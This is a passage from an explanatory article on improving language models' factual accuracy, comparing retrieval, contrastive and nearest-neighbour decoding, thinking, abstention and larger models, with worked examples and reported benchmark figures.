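Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, compared retrieving documents that a model had trained on with retrieving documents it had never seen. The training documents produced 72 to 92 percent of the gain that the unseen ones did. The models had at most 3 billion weights, so they had probably failed to store much of the training text. The experiment can't distinguish facts the models failed to store from facts they stored but couldn't recall, but retrieval helps in both cases.

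In the median case, a modest retrieval store with one token per model weight achieved 91 percent of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed. That result is based mainly on how much more probable the right answer became, which can differ from the gain in multiple-choice accuracy. Smaller models gained more in probability, while larger ones gained more in accuracy.

### Decoding rules that use outside text

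Most retrieval systems put passages in the prompt and leave decoding alone. A nearest-neighbour language model brings the outside text in at the decoding stage. It keeps a store of activations from many positions in a collection of documents, each paired with the token that came next. During generation it finds the stored activations closest to the current one, turns their next tokens into probabilities and mixes these with the model's own:

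p(w) = λ × p_neighbours(w) + (1 − λ) × p_model(w).

Suppose the model assigns 60 percent to the Haçienda and 40 percent to the Boardwalk, while the neighbours assign 10 percent and 90 percent. With λ at 0.25, the combined probabilities are 47.5 percent for the Haçienda and 52.5 percent for the Boardwalk. Decoding has corrected the answer, but with information from the stored documents.

Context-aware decoding starts from a passage in the prompt and uses the model without the passage as its weak predictor:

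score(w) = (1 + β) × s_with(w) − β × s_without(w).

This contrast favours tokens that the passage made more probable, which helps when the passage contradicts something mistaken or outdated that the model learned in pretraining. It can hurt accuracy when the two agree. Suppose the model gives the right answer, the Boardwalk, a probability of 70 percent with the passage and 60 percent without it, and gives the Apollo, which the passage also mentions, 30 percent with it and 5 percent without. At β = 1, the Boardwalk scores 0.7²/0.6, or 0.82, and the Apollo scores 0.3²/0.05, or 1.8. The contrast chooses the Apollo because the Boardwalk was already probable without the passage.

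Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, measured how often this happens. They gave six tuned models some ordinary passages and some that supported a false answer, and scored the models on whether they followed the passage:

| Method | Score on altered passages | Score on ordinary passages | Right answers made wrong on ordinary passages (percent) | Tokens processed, relative to sampling |
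|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | – | 1.00 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 12.2 | 1.18 |
| The same, with an instruction to use only the passage | 69.9 | 71.1 | 15.8 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | less than 0.1 | 1.71 |

Each method samples its replies, so some correct answers became wrong by chance, but context-aware decoding lost more correct answers than sampling again did. In one example, it changed the correct answer "111" to "two".

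Lee and colleagues' Accept-or-Repair method samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements with contrastive decoding and rejects any that repeat the model's memorised answer when the passage favours another. On ordinary passages, it changed only 4 of 24,639 right answers to wrong ones. Contrastive decoding seems useful here for repairing answers that fail a check, but harmful when applied to every answer.

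The check only matches wording, so it suits short answers copied from a text better than answers that need paraphrase or inference. It also doesn't detect false passages, so it is safer with private or updated documents than with unreliable web pages.

### Accuracy with and without search

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1 percent of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly without search, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 82.6 and 80.5 percent without search on Li's questions, though scores on the two question sets are not directly comparable.

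With search, the AI Overviews above Google's results answered 85 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded them to Gemini 3. The startup Oumi produced these figures for the *New York Times* by analysing 4,326 searches, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The 19-point gap between the 72 percent on SimpleQA Verified and this 91 percent is only a rough measure of what search adds, because SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection of the original questions and the two systems may differ in other ways.

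Models may also be improving faster at answering with search than from memory. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55 percent on Google DeepMind's search test and by 35 percent on its test without search.

Users can't always check a right answer by following its link. The Decoder reports that the linked pages failed to confirm 56 percent of the right answers in February, up from 37 percent in October. Google said the study behind these figures had "serious holes". News adds further difficulties because reports are new and questions may contain mistakes. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* tests six models with web search on questions from BBC reports in six languages, including versions with a false premise, and concludes that such systems can struggle to find correct information.

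### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost | Delay per answer | Freshness | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model or more pretraining | Very high at first, then more per answer if the model is larger | Often longer for a larger model | Fixed at training | Ability to train a model, or a better one to switch to | Misses rare facts, or stores facts it can't recall |
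| Tuning for better recall | Moderate, paid once | None | Fixed at training | Weights, or a vendor's tuning service | Blocks or erases other knowledge |
| Retrieval | Search or an index, plus longer prompts | A search and more text to read | As current as the documents | None | Finds a wrong passage, or the model ignores a right one |
| Thinking | Many extra tokens | Often the longest | Fixed at training | None | Invents an intermediate fact |
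| Contrastive decoding | From a few percent to a second model's computation | Usually small | Fixed, unless it uses a document | Token scores, and sometimes inner layers | Overturns right answers |
| Activation steering | Labelled examples, then almost nothing | Almost none | Fixed at training | Activations | Causes refusals or incoherent replies |
| Abstention | Small for an instruction, more for repeated sampling | Usually small | Can't update an answer | None for an instruction | Declines questions the model could answer |

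People who use a model through a company's website or API usually can't see its activations or full token scores, so their practical options are to have the model think before answering, let it search, let it abstain, or switch to a better model.

Using thinking on every question is wasteful. Of the 1,000 facts in the earlier calculation, GPT-5 recalls 616 without thinking and another 223 only with it, and it still misses about 160. Calderon and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to tell when a model needs thinking. A system could sample several quick answers and use thinking or search only when they disagree, though this would miss errors that the model makes consistently.

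### Is better recall worth pursuing if search exists?

Calderon and colleagues argue that knowledge stored in the weights is still worth improving when a model can search, because those facts are available at once and the model can combine them fluently. A history of Manchester's music scene may draw on dozens of facts about bands and clubs, and searching for each would be slow. Some knowledge also improves search. A model that recalls where Oasis first played can write a more precise query and has a reason to doubt a page that names the wrong club. Better recall also helps where search is impossible, such as on a phone without a connection.

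Even perfect recall would leave Gemma3-27B without 231 of the 1,000 facts, and no model can recall events from after its training. Recall also gives the reader no source to check. Fang and colleagues' small Llama model scored 74 percent on SimpleQA with documents, about what Gemini 3 Pro scored from memory on the cleaned-up version of the test. If the aim is to answer short factual questions, giving a cheap model good documents may be a better investment than improving a far larger model's recall.

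Search seems the better default for single facts, particularly obscure or changing ones, when the user can wait. The argument for recall is stronger in long answers, where a model states many facts in passing and is unlikely to look up each one.
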